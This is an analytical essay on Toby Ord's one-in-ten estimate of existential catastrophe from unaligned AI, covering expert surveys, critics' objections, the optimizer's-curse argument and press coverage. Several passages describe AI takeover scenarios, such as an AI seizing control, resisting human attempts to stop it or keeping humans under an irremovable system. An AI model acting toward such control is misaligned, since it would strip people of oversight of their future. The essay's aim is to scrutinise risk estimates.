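The survey answers were hard to reconcile. Respondents asked to name a year gave machines an even chance of being better than people at everything in 40 years, but those asked for a probability gave only 30 percent for the same period. Respondents also thought machines were a thousand times more likely to be better at every task within 20 years than at every occupation. The median respondent expected an even chance of automating the job of AI researcher in 50 years, ten years after machines were supposed to be better at everything.

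Forecasts also differed by where respondents had been undergraduates. The averaged date was 30 years away for those who had studied in Asia and 74 years away for those who had studied in North America. Many didn't realise how much they disagreed. AI Impacts reports that more than half thought their own view differed "not much" from the typical researcher's. It is therefore a stretch to speak of a single expert view, though an average of very different opinions may still be useful.

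### Does the survey support one in two?

The survey's headline result supports a higher number. Ord's hundred years end around 2120. When respondents named years for machines that beat people at every task, the median date for a 90 percent chance was about 2116. Taken literally, this answer would put the chance of such machines within Ord's period near 90 percent, and the estimate would come to 0.9 × 0.2, or 18 percent.

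The survey's question about occupations gave later dates. The averaged date of 2138 implies slightly less than an even chance by 2120, while the simple median of 90 years implies slightly more, so Ord's one in two is close to the survey's result on this more sceptical wording. His standard is also slightly easier to meet than the survey's, since he asks for AI that outperforms people at almost every task and doesn't require it to be cheaper.

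Ord mentions the 2138 date in an endnote and warns that the 2061 estimate may be quite unstable. He also had other grounds for the figure. He told Wiblin and colleagues that surveys of the public give about 50 percent too, and that his own knowledge of the field, which began with a degree in computer science, led him to a similar figure. He thought anyone with a wildly different number would have to justify it.

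Fodor objects to relying on AI researchers. He recalls that they expected too much from programs that manipulated symbols in the 1950s and 1960s, and from expert systems in the 1980s. He says they learn statistical and computational techniques, not how to extrapolate technological trends. They also have no special knowledge of how hard it is to write a novel, lead a country or teach mathematics, so he sees no reason to trust them on when machines will do everything better than people. He thinks cognitive psychologists might be slightly better placed. He also cites the gap between 2061 and 2138 as a sign that the answers aren't worth much.

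The forecasts made in 2016 can now be partly checked. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* compares the respondents' median forecasts for narrow tasks with what AI could do by early 2023, and concludes that they did fairly well, with a Brier score of 0.21. A Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as one or zero, so a perfect forecaster would score zero and someone who always said 50 percent would score 0.25. The respondents therefore did only slightly better than someone who always said 50 percent, and over seven years, whereas Ord's estimate covers a hundred. Grace and colleagues, who ran the survey, were fairly cautious about its forecasts, noting that political experts had done worse than crude extrapolation in a long-term study. But they argued that progress in areas such as computer hardware had been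 regular, and that averaging many people's predictions usually beats picking one person's.

Fodor's objection doesn't affect the estimate much, because he also gives AGI an even chance of arriving this century. Later surveys have tended to give an earlier date, but even if AGI were certain to arrive by 2120, Ord's estimate would rise only to 20 percent unless his figure for the chance of catastrophe once AGI exists also changed.

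### Why one in five?

The survey also asked about outcomes, and the answers were much less pessimistic than Ord's estimate. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point and to divide 100 percent among five possible long-run effects on humanity. The median answers were 20 percent for "extremely good", 25 percent for "good", 10 percent for "bad" and 5 percent for "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)".

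Ord quotes the 5 percent in Nautilus and finds it remarkable, since few fields have leading researchers who see a one in twenty chance that their ultimate goal would be extremely bad for humanity. But a reader can easily compare it with the wrong number. Respondents gave the 5 percent on the assumption that the machines exist, so it corresponds to Ord's one in five and not to his one in ten. Ord's figure is four times as high. Somebody who used the survey for both factors would get:

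0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025

That is one in forty. Ord accepts the researchers' view of when AGI might arrive but disagrees with their view of how it might go.

The comparison isn't exact, because the survey question had no time limit and didn't mention unaligned AI, and an outcome could destroy humanity's potential without striking everybody as "extremely bad". The median also doesn't show how high the most worried researchers' estimates were. If five researchers answered 0, 1, 5, 20 and 50 percent, their median would be 5 percent but their average about 15. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that his estimate is an average over a broad range of possibilities, so the survey's average would be the fairer comparison and might well be closer to his figure. AI Impacts warned that the 5 percent could turn out to be a misuse of small probabilities.

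Ord goes higher because he gives more weight to the people who work on alignment. He told Wiblin and colleagues that these researchers aren't very hopeful, and in 2018 he told an Effective Altruism audience in London that they have higher estimates of the risk than anyone else. They know the problem best, but people who think alignment is easy have little reason to spend a career on it. Alignment researchers would therefore be more worried than average even if the evidence were weak, so their reports of specific difficulties are better evidence than their level of concern.

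Wiblin also argued in the interview that it is odd for anyone to be 95 percent confident that AGI will go well, since nobody yet knows how it will work and it would be enormously influential. Ord agreed that this would be a strong claim, though not an unreasonable one. His co-interviewer Arden Koehler pointed out that Ord's own claim is strong too, because it gives people a one in five chance of bringing about, by their own actions, something that nobody wants, when surely nobody would finish building the system if the danger were obvious.

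Ord found this argument interesting but weaker than it looks. States built nuclear weapons partly because they could cause mutual destruction, so strategic incentives can favour a dangerous technology. He also expected the arguments about AI to remain uncertain, so that a rational person might put the risk at 20 percent while the people who put it lowest went ahead. This is another case of the unilateralist's curse, which explains how a catastrophe that most people want to avoid could happen, but gives no reason to settle on 20 percent.

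Ord described his method as an ordinary Bayesian one, in which a person starts with an initial probability and changes it as evidence arrives. He objected to starting near zero and making others prove the danger. He thought a sensible starting point for the chance that humanity stops making the decisions once AI surpasses people lies "somewhere between 5% and 95%". His own 20 percent is nearer the low end, but a critic who preferred 5 percent would still be inside that range. Multiplying the range by the one-in-two chance he gave to AI surpassing people produces an overall chance of 2.5 to 47.5 percent.

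### Loss of potential, with or without extinction

Ord's one in ten is not the chance that AI will kill everyone, though people often quote it that way. When Wiblin introduced the table in the interview, he said it listed the chance of each risk "causing a human extinction", and the episode's web page made the same mistake about AI. Later in the conversation Ord said, "I'm not claiming that AI is an extinction risk."

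He thought it unclear whether even a badly flawed AI system would want to kill everyone. Humans might be the most interesting thing it had access to, and it might keep them as a source of evidence that helped it achieve its goals. Ord would still count this outcome as an existential catastrophe.

The distinction affects which objections work. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum found Ord's estimates too high because it is so hard to kill the people in remote villages, in submarines and on the International Space Station. That is a reasonable point about a pandemic, but it doesn't apply to a scenario in which the villagers survive under a system that nobody can remove.

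If Ord gives any weight to survival under AI control, his probability of extinction from AI must be lower than one in ten, but he doesn't say how much lower. It would be one in twenty if he thought half of all AI catastrophes would kill everybody, and one in fifty if he thought a fifth would. A person who puts extinction from AI at 3 percent might therefore agree with Ord entirely. The survey's "extremely bad" category is similarly ambiguous, since extinction is only an example of it.

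### A hundred years, and what people do in them

The estimate covers the hundred years from about 2020. Ord uses "this century" and "the next hundred years" more or less interchangeably, although this century ends twenty years earlier.

Ord dates an existential catastrophe to the moment when humanity loses its potential, which may come long before anybody is harmed. He explained this to Wiblin and colleagues with the example of an asteroid. The existential catastrophe happens when the last day for launching a mission to deflect the asteroid passes, even though the impact comes later. An AI system that escaped human control for good in 2115 would therefore count toward the estimate even if its worst effects came in 2130.

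One in ten over a century averages out to roughly one in a thousand per year, but in Ord's view the risk isn't spread evenly. He said in 2020 that he didn't think a catastrophe from AI or engineered pandemics could really happen the following year. He expected the danger to rise as the technologies matured, so most of the 10 percent belongs to later years.

The figure also takes into account how people will respond to the danger. Ord writes that his estimates would have been substantially higher if he had assumed "business as usual", meaning that concern and spending stay at today's level. He told Wiblin and colleagues that, on that assumption, the figure for all risks together would be about one in three instead of one in six. In 2018 he had told the London audience that it might be one in three or even one in two if humanity failed to deal with the risks properly. He compares the situation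 to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun. He thinks people will remove one before it is time to pull the trigger, and might remove the other if they really try.

He expected the response to come mainly because, as AI and biotechnology improved, people would see signs of their power that they couldn't ignore, and near misses would alert them to the danger. He also hoped that people already worried about these risks would persuade others before then.

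Ord gives no separate business-as-usual figure for AI. If every risk rose in proportion to the total, AI's would double to about one in five. With an even chance of AGI, the chance of catastrophe after AGI would then be two in five. This is only an extrapolation, but Ord's own estimate of one in five for catastrophe after AGI already includes the extra safety work he expects people to do, so the risk at the current level of effort should be higher.

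Ord admitted that allowing for the response makes his estimate partly a forecast of whether people will take advice like his. But he thought business as usual was even harder to define, because it could mean that spending stays constant or that it keeps growing at the same rate. The plain probability that something happens at least has a clear meaning.

### The margin of three

Ord warns of "significant uncertainty" in the table's caption and says that each estimate could easily be a factor of three higher or lower. For AI this gives a range of roughly 3 to 30 percent. If the chance of AGI is even, the chance of catastrophe after AGI would be between about 7 and 60 percent. The survey's 5 percent is just below that second range.

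Michael Aird, who worked with the research group Convergence Analysis, thought Ord's factor-of-three margin was too narrow. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020), he praised the table but joked that the margin sounded remarkably certain for such a topic. He suggested that perhaps the estimates could easily be off by a factor of three, and by a factor of 10 to 50 "if they really put their backs into it". His serious point was that someone can research existential risk for years and still not know how many zeros the number should have.

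Aird also noticed that the risk could turn out to be a hundred times lower than one in ten but not a hundred times higher, because no probability exceeds one. Fodor's estimate is 200 times lower than Ord's. Aird was surprised that Ord gave such a tight range, because Ord had argued in the book and in earlier papers that people should allow for the chance that their whole argument is mistaken.

A commenter called MichaelStJules, who hadn't read the book, suggested that "the right order of magnitude" and "within a factor of three" would be the same claim if Ord rounded each estimate to the nearest power of ten, such as one in ten, one in a hundred or one in a thousand. On a logarithmic scale, where equal steps mean equal multiples, the halfway point between two neighbouring powers of ten is √10, or about 3.16, times the smaller one. An estimate that differed from the rounded figure by more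 than that factor would have rounded to a different power.

Aird accepted that this explanation was at least roughly correct. It explains why Ord chose the number three, but it doesn't justify his confidence in the power of ten, which Aird had questioned. The table also doesn't quite follow the rule. Ord gives one in thirty for engineered pandemics, which is about halfway between one in ten and one in a hundred, but one in fifty for a group of miscellaneous risks, so he was apparently willing to be more precise than a power of ten when he thought he could be.

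MichaelStJules took Ord's caption to mean that new information couldn't move him by more than a factor of three. Aird thought this possible but noted that "easily" leaves room for larger errors. Ord's other remarks support the looser reading. He told Wiblin and colleagues that his number wasn't all that different from 2 percent, which is a factor of five lower and so outside that factor-of-three margin. In the book he says that it wouldn't take all that much evidence to shift someone between one in a hundred and his own figure. He also said that the large, uncertain risks could change most with a small amount of new evidence.

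An average can hide a lot of uncertainty. Suppose someone thinks alignment is equally likely to prove easy, with a 2 percent risk from AI, or hard, with an 18 percent risk. Their estimate is 10 percent, but it will change to either 2 or 18 percent once they learn which is true. It is reasonable to think that Ord would not be surprised to end up anywhere from 3 to 30 percent, and that good evidence could take him below 3 percent.

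### Which AI catastrophes did Ord count?

Aird's other complaint was that Ord never says exactly what "unaligned AI" covers. He listed five kinds of catastrophe that the estimate might or might not include:

1. AI systems that aren't trying to follow their operators' instructions or values, such as the one that seizes control in Ord's main scenario.
2. AI systems that are trying to follow them but make catastrophic mistakes.
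3. AI systems that successfully serve their operators at the expense of everyone else, for example by giving a dictator what he wants.
4. AI systems that serve what humanity believes it values, when this isn't what people truly value or would value after more thought.
5. AI systems without goals of their own that make the world more dangerous as a side effect, for instance by upsetting the balance between nuclear powers.

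Ord writes mostly about the first kind, but he also mentions developers with other priorities, the slow slide and deliberate misuse. Aird saw three ways to read the one in ten:

- **A:** All these catastrophes together come to about one in ten.
- **B:** Some of them come to one in ten, and the rest are negligible.
- **C:** Some of them come to one in ten, and the rest are significant but Ord didn't estimate them.

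Aird doubted B because the table includes exploding stars at one in a billion, and Ord presumably thought the remaining dangers from AI were larger than that. Aird tentatively thought that each of the first four kinds could contribute a lot, and that none outweighed the other three combined. If Ord meant B or C, Aird thought he might have reason to be more worried than the one-in-ten estimate suggests.

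Reading C fits badly with Ord's total. If the risks in the table are independent, they combine to about 18 percent, already slightly more than the one in six he gives for everything. Another significant danger from AI that the table omits would push the combined figure further above his total. The numbers are too rough to rule out such a danger, but if Ord thought AI posed a second large risk, he should have given a higher total.

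The interview points towards something close to A. Ord's one in five was the chance that humanity loses its "whole potential" once something more intelligent exists, however the loss happens. This would include a gradual loss, a sudden takeover, or a catastrophic mistake by a well-meaning system. But the calculation requires AI that surpasses people, so it leaves out cases of the fifth kind in which weaker systems cause the harm. If such systems helped to start a war, Ord may have counted it under nuclear weapons.

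It is hardest to tell whether the figure covers misuse. A dictator who used obedient AGI to rule forever would have destroyed humanity's potential, but the AI would be aligned with him, and Ord described his 10 percent as the chance that "we lost control of the future". Ord could have counted this case under "other anthropogenic risks", a separate category that he puts at one in fifty and that includes dystopian scenarios. One in ten may therefore be a little lower than Ord's own estimate of the total danger from AI, whoever controls it.

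## Why does AI rank above every other risk in the book?

AI ranks first in Table 6.1 because Ord gives an even chance that people will build something able to take control of the future, and a one in five chance that humanity would then lose that control. He thinks most of the book's other dangers are either much less likely to happen or much easier to survive. The dangers scientists understand best rank near the bottom, and the most speculative rank at the top. This pattern either reflects the real risks or results from Ord's way of ranking very uncertain guesses, as a critic argued in 2026.

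### Ord's estimates

Aird (2020) copied Ord's figures into a database of existential risk estimates. Each is the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. From highest to lowest:

| Source of the catastrophe | Ord's estimate | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
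| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% |
| **All natural risks** | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
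| **All anthropogenic risks** | 1 in 6 | 17% |
| **Total** | 1 in 6 | 17% |

The table's "other environmental damage" row covers problems such as overpopulation, exhaustion of critical resources and loss of biodiversity. "Other anthropogenic risks" covers dystopian scenarios, nanotechnology, aliens, microbes brought back from other planets, and radical scientific experiments. "Unforeseen" risks are those nobody has thought of yet. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Aird wrote that all three figures surprised him. He tentatively suspected that the figure for environmental damage was too high, since it equals the one for nuclear war and is ten times the one for natural pandemics.

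### Natural risks

Natural risks rank low because humanity has already lived with them for so long. Ord worked out how much this proves with two Oxford colleagues. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, assumed that the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes, μ, has stayed roughly constant. The chance of surviving for *t* years is then:

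P(survival) = e^(−μt)

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If μ were 0.000069, or roughly one in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would be:

e^(−0.000069 × 200,000) ≈ 0.000001

At a rate that high, humanity would have had a one-in-a-million chance of surviving this long, so the team considered it almost certain that the true rate is lower. They thought the rate was likely below one in 87,000 a year, because at that rate humanity would have had only a one-in-ten chance of surviving. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo* about two million years ago lowers the second bound to one in 870,000 a year.

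Over a century, these three bounds come to roughly one in 140, one in 870 and one in 8,700. Ord's estimate of one in 10,000 for all natural risks is slightly below the lowest of them. Nearly all of that estimate comes from supervolcanoes, which he thinks are a hundred times as dangerous as asteroids and comets.

This calculation could be biased, because only survivors can do it. If a species takes 200,000 years to develop science, its scientists will always find a long record of survival, however dangerous the world has been. The team tested this with four models of how long a species takes to start making scientific observations. In the simplest, the change happens by chance at a constant rate, and the bounds loosen by less than a factor of two even if the change is extremely slow. In a very dangerous world, the few species that developed science would have done so early, and would see a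 short record of survival. The bound fails only if developing science early is almost impossible, which the team found implausible. They also checked the bound against the survival of *Homo erectus*, which lasted over 1.7 million years, and the fossil record, which shows 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years.

The bound covers only dangers that have not increased. Modern travel could spread a natural disease that would once have died out locally, so Ord puts "naturally" arising pandemics among the future risks, although he thinks modern medicine may offset the effect of travel. A government might also mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. The argument is about extinction and is a weaker guide to the chance of an unrecoverable collapse.

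None of this helps with anthropogenic risks. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues argued that these are probably larger than natural ones, citing Kennedy's estimate that the chance of nuclear war in 1962 was at least one in three. If only one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the risk that year would have been about one in 3,000, more than four times their loosest bound on natural risk. This is a reason to rank human dangers above natural ones, but not to rank AI above nuclear war.

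### Nuclear war and climate change

Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he had expected a higher figure for nuclear war before he researched the book. He now gives about a 5 percent chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next century, and about a 2 percent chance that such a war would end humanity's potential:

0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001

Ord's second number, 2 percent, is low because nobody has shown how a nuclear war would kill everyone or prevent the survivors from rebuilding. Some specialists put it much lower. Aird's database includes an estimate by Luke Oman, who co-wrote a 2007 study of a war that puts 150 million tonnes of soot into the air. Oman thought the chance of nobody surviving this war was between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. That is 200 to 2,000 times lower than Ord's estimate, although Ord also counts unrecoverable collapse.

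Ord approached climate change by looking for a way it could end all complex life. The most extreme would be a runaway greenhouse effect, in which the oceans evaporate, the vapour traps more heat, and the Earth ends up like Venus. According to a paper he found in *Nature*, no amount of carbon dioxide could cause this without a brighter sun or a closer orbit. He was more alarmed by a "moist greenhouse", which might add about 40°C. Scientists think this probably can't happen either, but they are less sure, and it may be possible according to some models. Ord also pointed out that a single paper can justify only limited confidence. His estimate of one in a thousand allows for some chance that the science is wrong.

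These two rows count only the catastrophes that nuclear war or climate change would cause directly. Ord separately considers risk factors, which make other existential catastrophes more likely. He guesses that about a tenth of all existential risk this century would disappear if the great powers were certain not to fight one another. A tenth of one in six is about 1.7 percentage points, or 17 times the figure for nuclear war in Table 6.1. He guesses that climate change, as a risk factor, adds between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. The AI row may include some of the danger from war, since governments that fear each other have more reason to rush AI development.

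### Engineered pandemics and AI

Ord thinks an engineered pandemic is over 300 times as likely as a natural one to destroy humanity's potential, because evolution selects diseases for spreading rather than for killing people, and a disease that kills its host too quickly may spread less. A weapons programme, or a cult that wanted everybody dead, could select directly for lethality.

Ord attributes little of the risk from engineered pandemics to scientists who make diseases more dangerous in order to study them. The modified diseases could escape, but they are usually only somewhat worse than the wild versions. He worries more about states, which have more resources, and terrorist groups such as cults, which are more likely to want to kill everyone.

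In 2017 the biosecurity researcher Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who co-wrote the natural-risk paper with Ord, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from biowarfare or bioterrorism at 0.00019 percent a year, or about one in 5,000 over a century. That is roughly 175 times lower than Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics. His second-highest estimate for a specific danger is therefore nearly as open to dispute as his highest, the one for AI.

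Deliberate effort matters even more in Ord's argument about AI. Ash from a volcano doesn't look for survivors, and people can adapt to it. An AI system that wanted control would respond to whatever people did to stop it. This helps explain why Ord gives AI such a high chance of causing permanent harm. It is clearest next to his breakdown for nuclear war:

| | Chance that it happens | Chance that humanity's potential is lost if it does | Result |
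|---|---|---|---|
| Full-scale nuclear war | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| AI that surpasses humanity | 50% | 20% | 10% |

Ord rates the risk from AI a hundred times higher than the risk from nuclear war because he thinks AGI is ten times as likely to be developed as a nuclear war is to happen, and ten times as likely to cause an existential catastrophe if it does. The first difference is fairly easy to defend, since many companies and governments are trying to build AGI and almost nobody wants a nuclear war. The second is much harder to defend. Scientists have models of soot, temperature and harvests, which suggest that some people would survive a nuclear winter. Nobody has a comparable model of what happens after AGI, so nobody can rule out a catastrophe or establish its probability.

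### How much of the total is AI?

If the risks are independent, humanity gets through the century only by avoiding each of them in turn, so the chances of avoiding them multiply. Leaving out asteroids and exploding stars, which are too small to matter:

1 − (0.9 × 0.967 × 0.967 × 0.98 × 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.9999 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.18

If the risks were independent, the combined risk would be about one in five and a half, close to Ord's one in six given how roughly he rounded the individual estimates. But they aren't quite independent, since a world that can't cooperate on AI may not cooperate on biological weapons either. If the dangers tend to occur in the same possible futures, the combined risk is a little lower.

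The rows of Ord's table sum to 19 percent, and AI accounts for a little over half of that. AI, engineered pandemics, unforeseen anthropogenic risks and other anthropogenic risks together make up more than 98 percent of the sum. If the risks are treated as independent, removing nuclear war, climate change, environmental damage and every natural danger would lower the combined risk only from about 17.8 to 17.6 percent.

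Ord's estimate of total existential risk is very sensitive to his figure for AI. The other risks combine to about 9 percent, or one in eleven. Ord says the AI figure could easily be off by a factor of three. If it is three times too low, the total rises to about 36 percent. If it is three times too high, the total falls to about 12 percent, and AI only ties with engineered pandemics and unforeseen risks at one in thirty.

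Other rankings also tend to put AI at or near the top. Grilo (2022), in *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes*, ranked the risks using mostly forecasts from Metaculus, a forecasting website, and his own guesses. AI had about the same relative importance as in Ord's table, while climate change and engineered diseases had somewhat less. This is modest support for Ord's ranking, because people who forecast existential risks have often read one another, and many had probably read Ord.

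### Is the pattern real?

Every risk with good evidence is small, and every large risk is speculative. A careful estimator would expect some of this pattern, even though it may seem suspicious. Much of the best evidence about a danger is a long record of surviving it, and such a record means the danger is small. If asteroids often destroyed dominant species, there would be no one to study asteroids. A danger that people have never faced has no such record to lower the estimate.

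This explains why the well-understood risks rank low, but not why AI and engineered pandemics should rank as high as they do. A poorly understood danger could carry a risk of one in ten or one in a million. When people estimate the risks of many such dangers, the ones they overestimate most may end up at the top.

Statisticians and economists call this the optimizer's curse. In an auction, the bidder with the highest guess of an object's worth wins, and so has probably paid too much. The pseudonymous blogger titotal applied the idea to existential risk in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (June 2026). In his simplest example, the true chance of causing extinction is 0.25 percent for threat A and 1 percent for threat B. A researcher gets B nearly right, at 1.1 percent, but overestimates A eightfold, at 2 percent. This error makes A look like the bigger danger.

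### titotal's model

To find out how large the effect might be, titotal simulated an imaginary researcher who ranks a hundred threats:

1. **True risks.** The program gives each threat a true probability of causing extinction. The lowest possible is one in ten million, and larger risks are rarer according to a power law, a pattern that also approximately fits earthquakes, war deaths and terrorist attacks. In his main version, a threat is ten times less likely to exceed any given level of risk than to exceed a level ten times lower.
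2. **Errors.** The program multiplies each true risk by a random error, which is equally likely to raise or lower it. About 68 percent of the time the estimate lands within two orders of magnitude of the truth, meaning between a hundred times too low and a hundred times too high. It rounds any estimate above 100 percent down to 100.
3. **Ranking.** The researcher sees only the estimates and picks the threat with the highest one.
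4. **Repetition.** The program does this several thousand times and compares the top threat's estimated risk with its true risk.

In one run, the top threat appeared to have a 6.64 percent chance of causing extinction when the true chance was 0.00002 percent. Across all runs, the median overestimate was about 60,000-fold. The top threat typically appeared to have a one in a hundred chance of causing extinction when the true chance was closer to one in a million.

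The factor is this large because the errors are. Among a hundred random draws from a bell curve, the largest is usually about two and a half standard deviations above the average. One standard deviation here is a factor of 100, so the largest overestimate is by a factor of around 100,000. The true risks mostly lie within a factor of 100 of one another, so an error that size can take a threat to the top of the ranking.

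The result changed a lot when titotal varied his assumptions:

| Assumption | Median overestimate of the top threat |
|---|---|
| Main version: 100 threats, errors of two orders of magnitude | about 60,000-fold |
| 10 threats | about 1,000-fold |
| 1,000 threats | about a million-fold |
| Errors of one order of magnitude | about 600-fold, by his rule of thumb |
| Researcher underestimates every threat, on average 1,000-fold | about 10-fold |

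Ord's table has only eleven rows, but titotal thinks a hundred threats is a fairer count, because people also consider threats and dismiss them, and a different error could have put one of those on the list. He could make the curse go away only by combining several favourable assumptions, such as ten threats, small errors, a wide spread of true risks and a researcher who badly underestimates everything.

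Another simulation bears more directly on why AI ranks above nuclear war. He divided the hundred threats into fifty "grounded" ones, estimated with errors of one order of magnitude, and fifty "speculative" ones, with errors of two, and drew the true risks for both groups from the same distribution. The top speculative threat typically looked 175 times as dangerous as the top grounded one, but the grounded one was really four times as dangerous as the speculative one. Ord rates AI as 100 times riskier than nuclear war, and error alone could produce a gap that large. He doesn't claim that Ord should put nuclear war first, since that depends on how uncertain Ord thinks each estimate is.

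### Objections to the model

The pseudonymous blogger acknowledges that no one can check the model against real extinctions and that the power law is "a little dodgy". The examples that support it mostly compare events of one kind, such as small and large earthquakes, whereas a list of existential risks compares different kinds of danger. He left out correlated errors, which would probably weaken the curse. He also warns that the post hasn't been peer reviewed, that he isn't an expert on all its subjects, and that the true overestimate could be orders of magnitude higher or lower than his headline number.

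Critics of titotal's argument focused on its assumptions. A commenter called dan.pandori said that the choice of parameters fully explained the result, because the true risks fell in too narrow a range, roughly one in ten million to one in 100,000, while the errors covered about eight orders of magnitude. In response, titotal widened the spread of true risks and reduced the errors to one and a half orders of magnitude, and the median overestimate was still over 100-fold. He added that experts' answers to some survey questions differ by eleven orders of magnitude, and he had argued in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that there is often no reliable way to estimate the steps that matter most. Correcting a 100-fold overestimate would lower Ord's figure for AI from one in ten to one in a thousand, the same as his figure for nuclear war.

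Jack_S, another commenter, objected that the model practically excludes very dangerous threats from the start, and the arithmetic supports him. Under titotal's main power law, the chance that a given threat has a true risk above 1 percent is one in 100,000, so the chance that any of the hundred does is about one in a thousand. A simulated researcher who announces a 10 percent risk is almost certainly wrong because of how titotal built the imaginary world. Ord and his critics disagree about whether the real world contains such threats, and the simulation can't settle that.

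Jim Buhler made the related point that existential risks have no reference class to compare an estimate with. In global health, by contrast, researchers have measured many programmes and know that very few are spectacularly good, so they have grounds to distrust a spectacular result from a weak study. Suppose a person estimates an existential risk at 10 percent and expects to be wrong by about one order of magnitude. If she had good reason to think that such threats usually carry a risk of around one in 10,000, with a similar spread, she should settle at about one in 300, halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale. If she had started from one in 100, she should settle at about one in 30. The correction depends almost as much on the starting point as on the estimate, and people don't agree on a starting point.

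Applying the headline correction to Ord's figure means dividing one in ten by 50,000. The result is one in 500,000, which would put AI far below supervolcanoes. If AGI still has an even chance of arriving this century, the chance that humanity then loses its future would have to be about one in 250,000. Even Fodor's estimates, which are far lower than Ord's, imply a chance of about one in a thousand. It is hard to see what could justify odds as low as one in 250,000 for machines that nobody has built. The full correction looks too large for AI, though a smaller one may still be right.

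Averaging many people's estimates should also reduce errors, as dan.pandori pointed out, but only to the extent that people make different mistakes, and they may well share some. According to titotal, a small, closely connected community overestimated the danger from AI early on and passed the mistake to everybody else. Jack_S finds this far-fetched. He says that researchers from very different backgrounds came to worry about AI because of the arguments, and that evidence such as AI systems' growing ability to carry out cyberattacks has since given them more reason to worry.

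Aird's database contains some evidence for both of them. Participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks gave a median 5 percent chance that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the same for weapons made with molecular nanotechnology. Twelve years later, Ord gave nanotechnology and four other dangers a combined 2 percent. A speculative risk can therefore tie for first place in a ranking and later drop a long way, as titotal would predict. But AI stayed at the top, and Ord's figure for it was twice the 2008 median, though his covers more than extinction.

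## How did the estimate spread through the press and into policy?

Most readers who came across Ord's numbers in 2020 saw the total, a one in six chance that humanity loses its future within a hundred years. AI accounts for more than half of that total, but many journalists left out its share, and several reported the total as the chance of human extinction rather than of losing humanity's future. Politicians took up Ord's ideas more readily than his numbers. He wrote for the UN, and a British prime minister quoted him there in a speech about climate change. According to Ord, public and government interest in the danger from AI changed dramatically only after ChatGPT appeared and some of the best-known AI researchers spoke out.

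### The first coverage

Covid-19 ruled out a publicity tour and gave editors a reason to write about disease. On 6 March 2020, the day after the British launch, the Guardian published Ord's *Why we need worst-case thinking to prevent pandemics* (2020), so many newspaper readers first encountered the book as a warning about pandemics. Times Higher Education had interviewed him before the launch but printed no probabilities. Its reporter mentioned unaligned AI once, at the end of a list that began with asteroids, and gave more space to Ord's complaint that climate researchers neglect the worst outcomes.

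Tom Chivers, who had written a book on a similar subject, reviewed *The Precipice* for *The Spectator*. Chivers (2020), in *How close is humanity to destroying itself?*, correctly defined existential risk as a danger that everyone dies "or at least that our future will be irrevocably lessened". He reported Ord's overall estimate of one in six and the comparison with Russian roulette. But for AI, he wrote only that researchers saw about a one in 20 chance of it causing human extinction, and did not give Ord's one in ten. The magazine repeated the one in 20 claim in a pull quote.

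The figure in the Spectator is the 5 percent from the 2016 survey without its conditions. The researchers were judging "extremely bad" outcomes in general and assumed that the machines already existed. A Spectator reader who later saw Ord's one in ten would have thought he was twice as worried as the researchers, but on a like-for-like basis he was four times as worried.

### Why one in six became the headline

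Axios opened its article with Ord's one-in-six figure and correctly described it as the chance of an "existential catastrophe". The Sunday Times reviewer put the odds that civilisation would not last the century at one in six, and the bookseller NHBS still uses that line to advertise the book. The Israeli newspaper Globes, which interviewed Ord after the first year of the pandemic, opened with the same number and added that it gets more disturbing the longer you think about it.

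Ord's total of one in six was easy to convey as Russian roulette, an image that Lofthouse notes Rees had already used in his 2003 book. One in ten has no such familiar image, and a journalist who prints it also has to explain what unaligned AI is and why it might be dangerous. The interviewer for AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* spent several paragraphs on this. Ord had told the interviewer that researchers despair when people hear about AI risk and picture robots taking over.

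The total alone doesn't show how much of it depends on AI. Ord's other estimates combine to about one in eleven, so a reader who rejected the AI argument entirely should have cut the total nearly in half. Axios's readers couldn't have worked this out, because the article named AI and engineered pandemics as the biggest dangers without giving Ord's estimate for either.

Times Higher Education, Axios and AlterNet all repeated another of Ord's comparisons, that the world spends more on ice cream than on preventing its own destruction.

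AlterNet reported the one in ten accurately, as the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Its interviewer added that nobody could say clearly how this would lead to "something like an extinction event". Lofthouse described the one in ten as the chance of unaligned AI "subverting its human masters", which is close to Ord's meaning. But he illustrated it with a scenario in which an AI poisons the internet until nothing works and civilisation falls apart. In Ord's main scenario the machines might work perfectly well, and a broken internet would count as an existential catastrophe only if people could never recover from it. Lofthouse also said that the danger could come "within the next decade or two", whereas Ord's estimate covers a century.

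### When catastrophe became extinction

The clearest error was in the description of a Vox podcast episode, *Toby Ord on existential risk, Donald Trump, and thinking in probabilities*, released on 9 April 2020. It said Ord predicts a one in six chance of humanity "going completely extinct" by the end of the twenty-first century, but his figure also covers collapse and dystopia and runs to about 2120.

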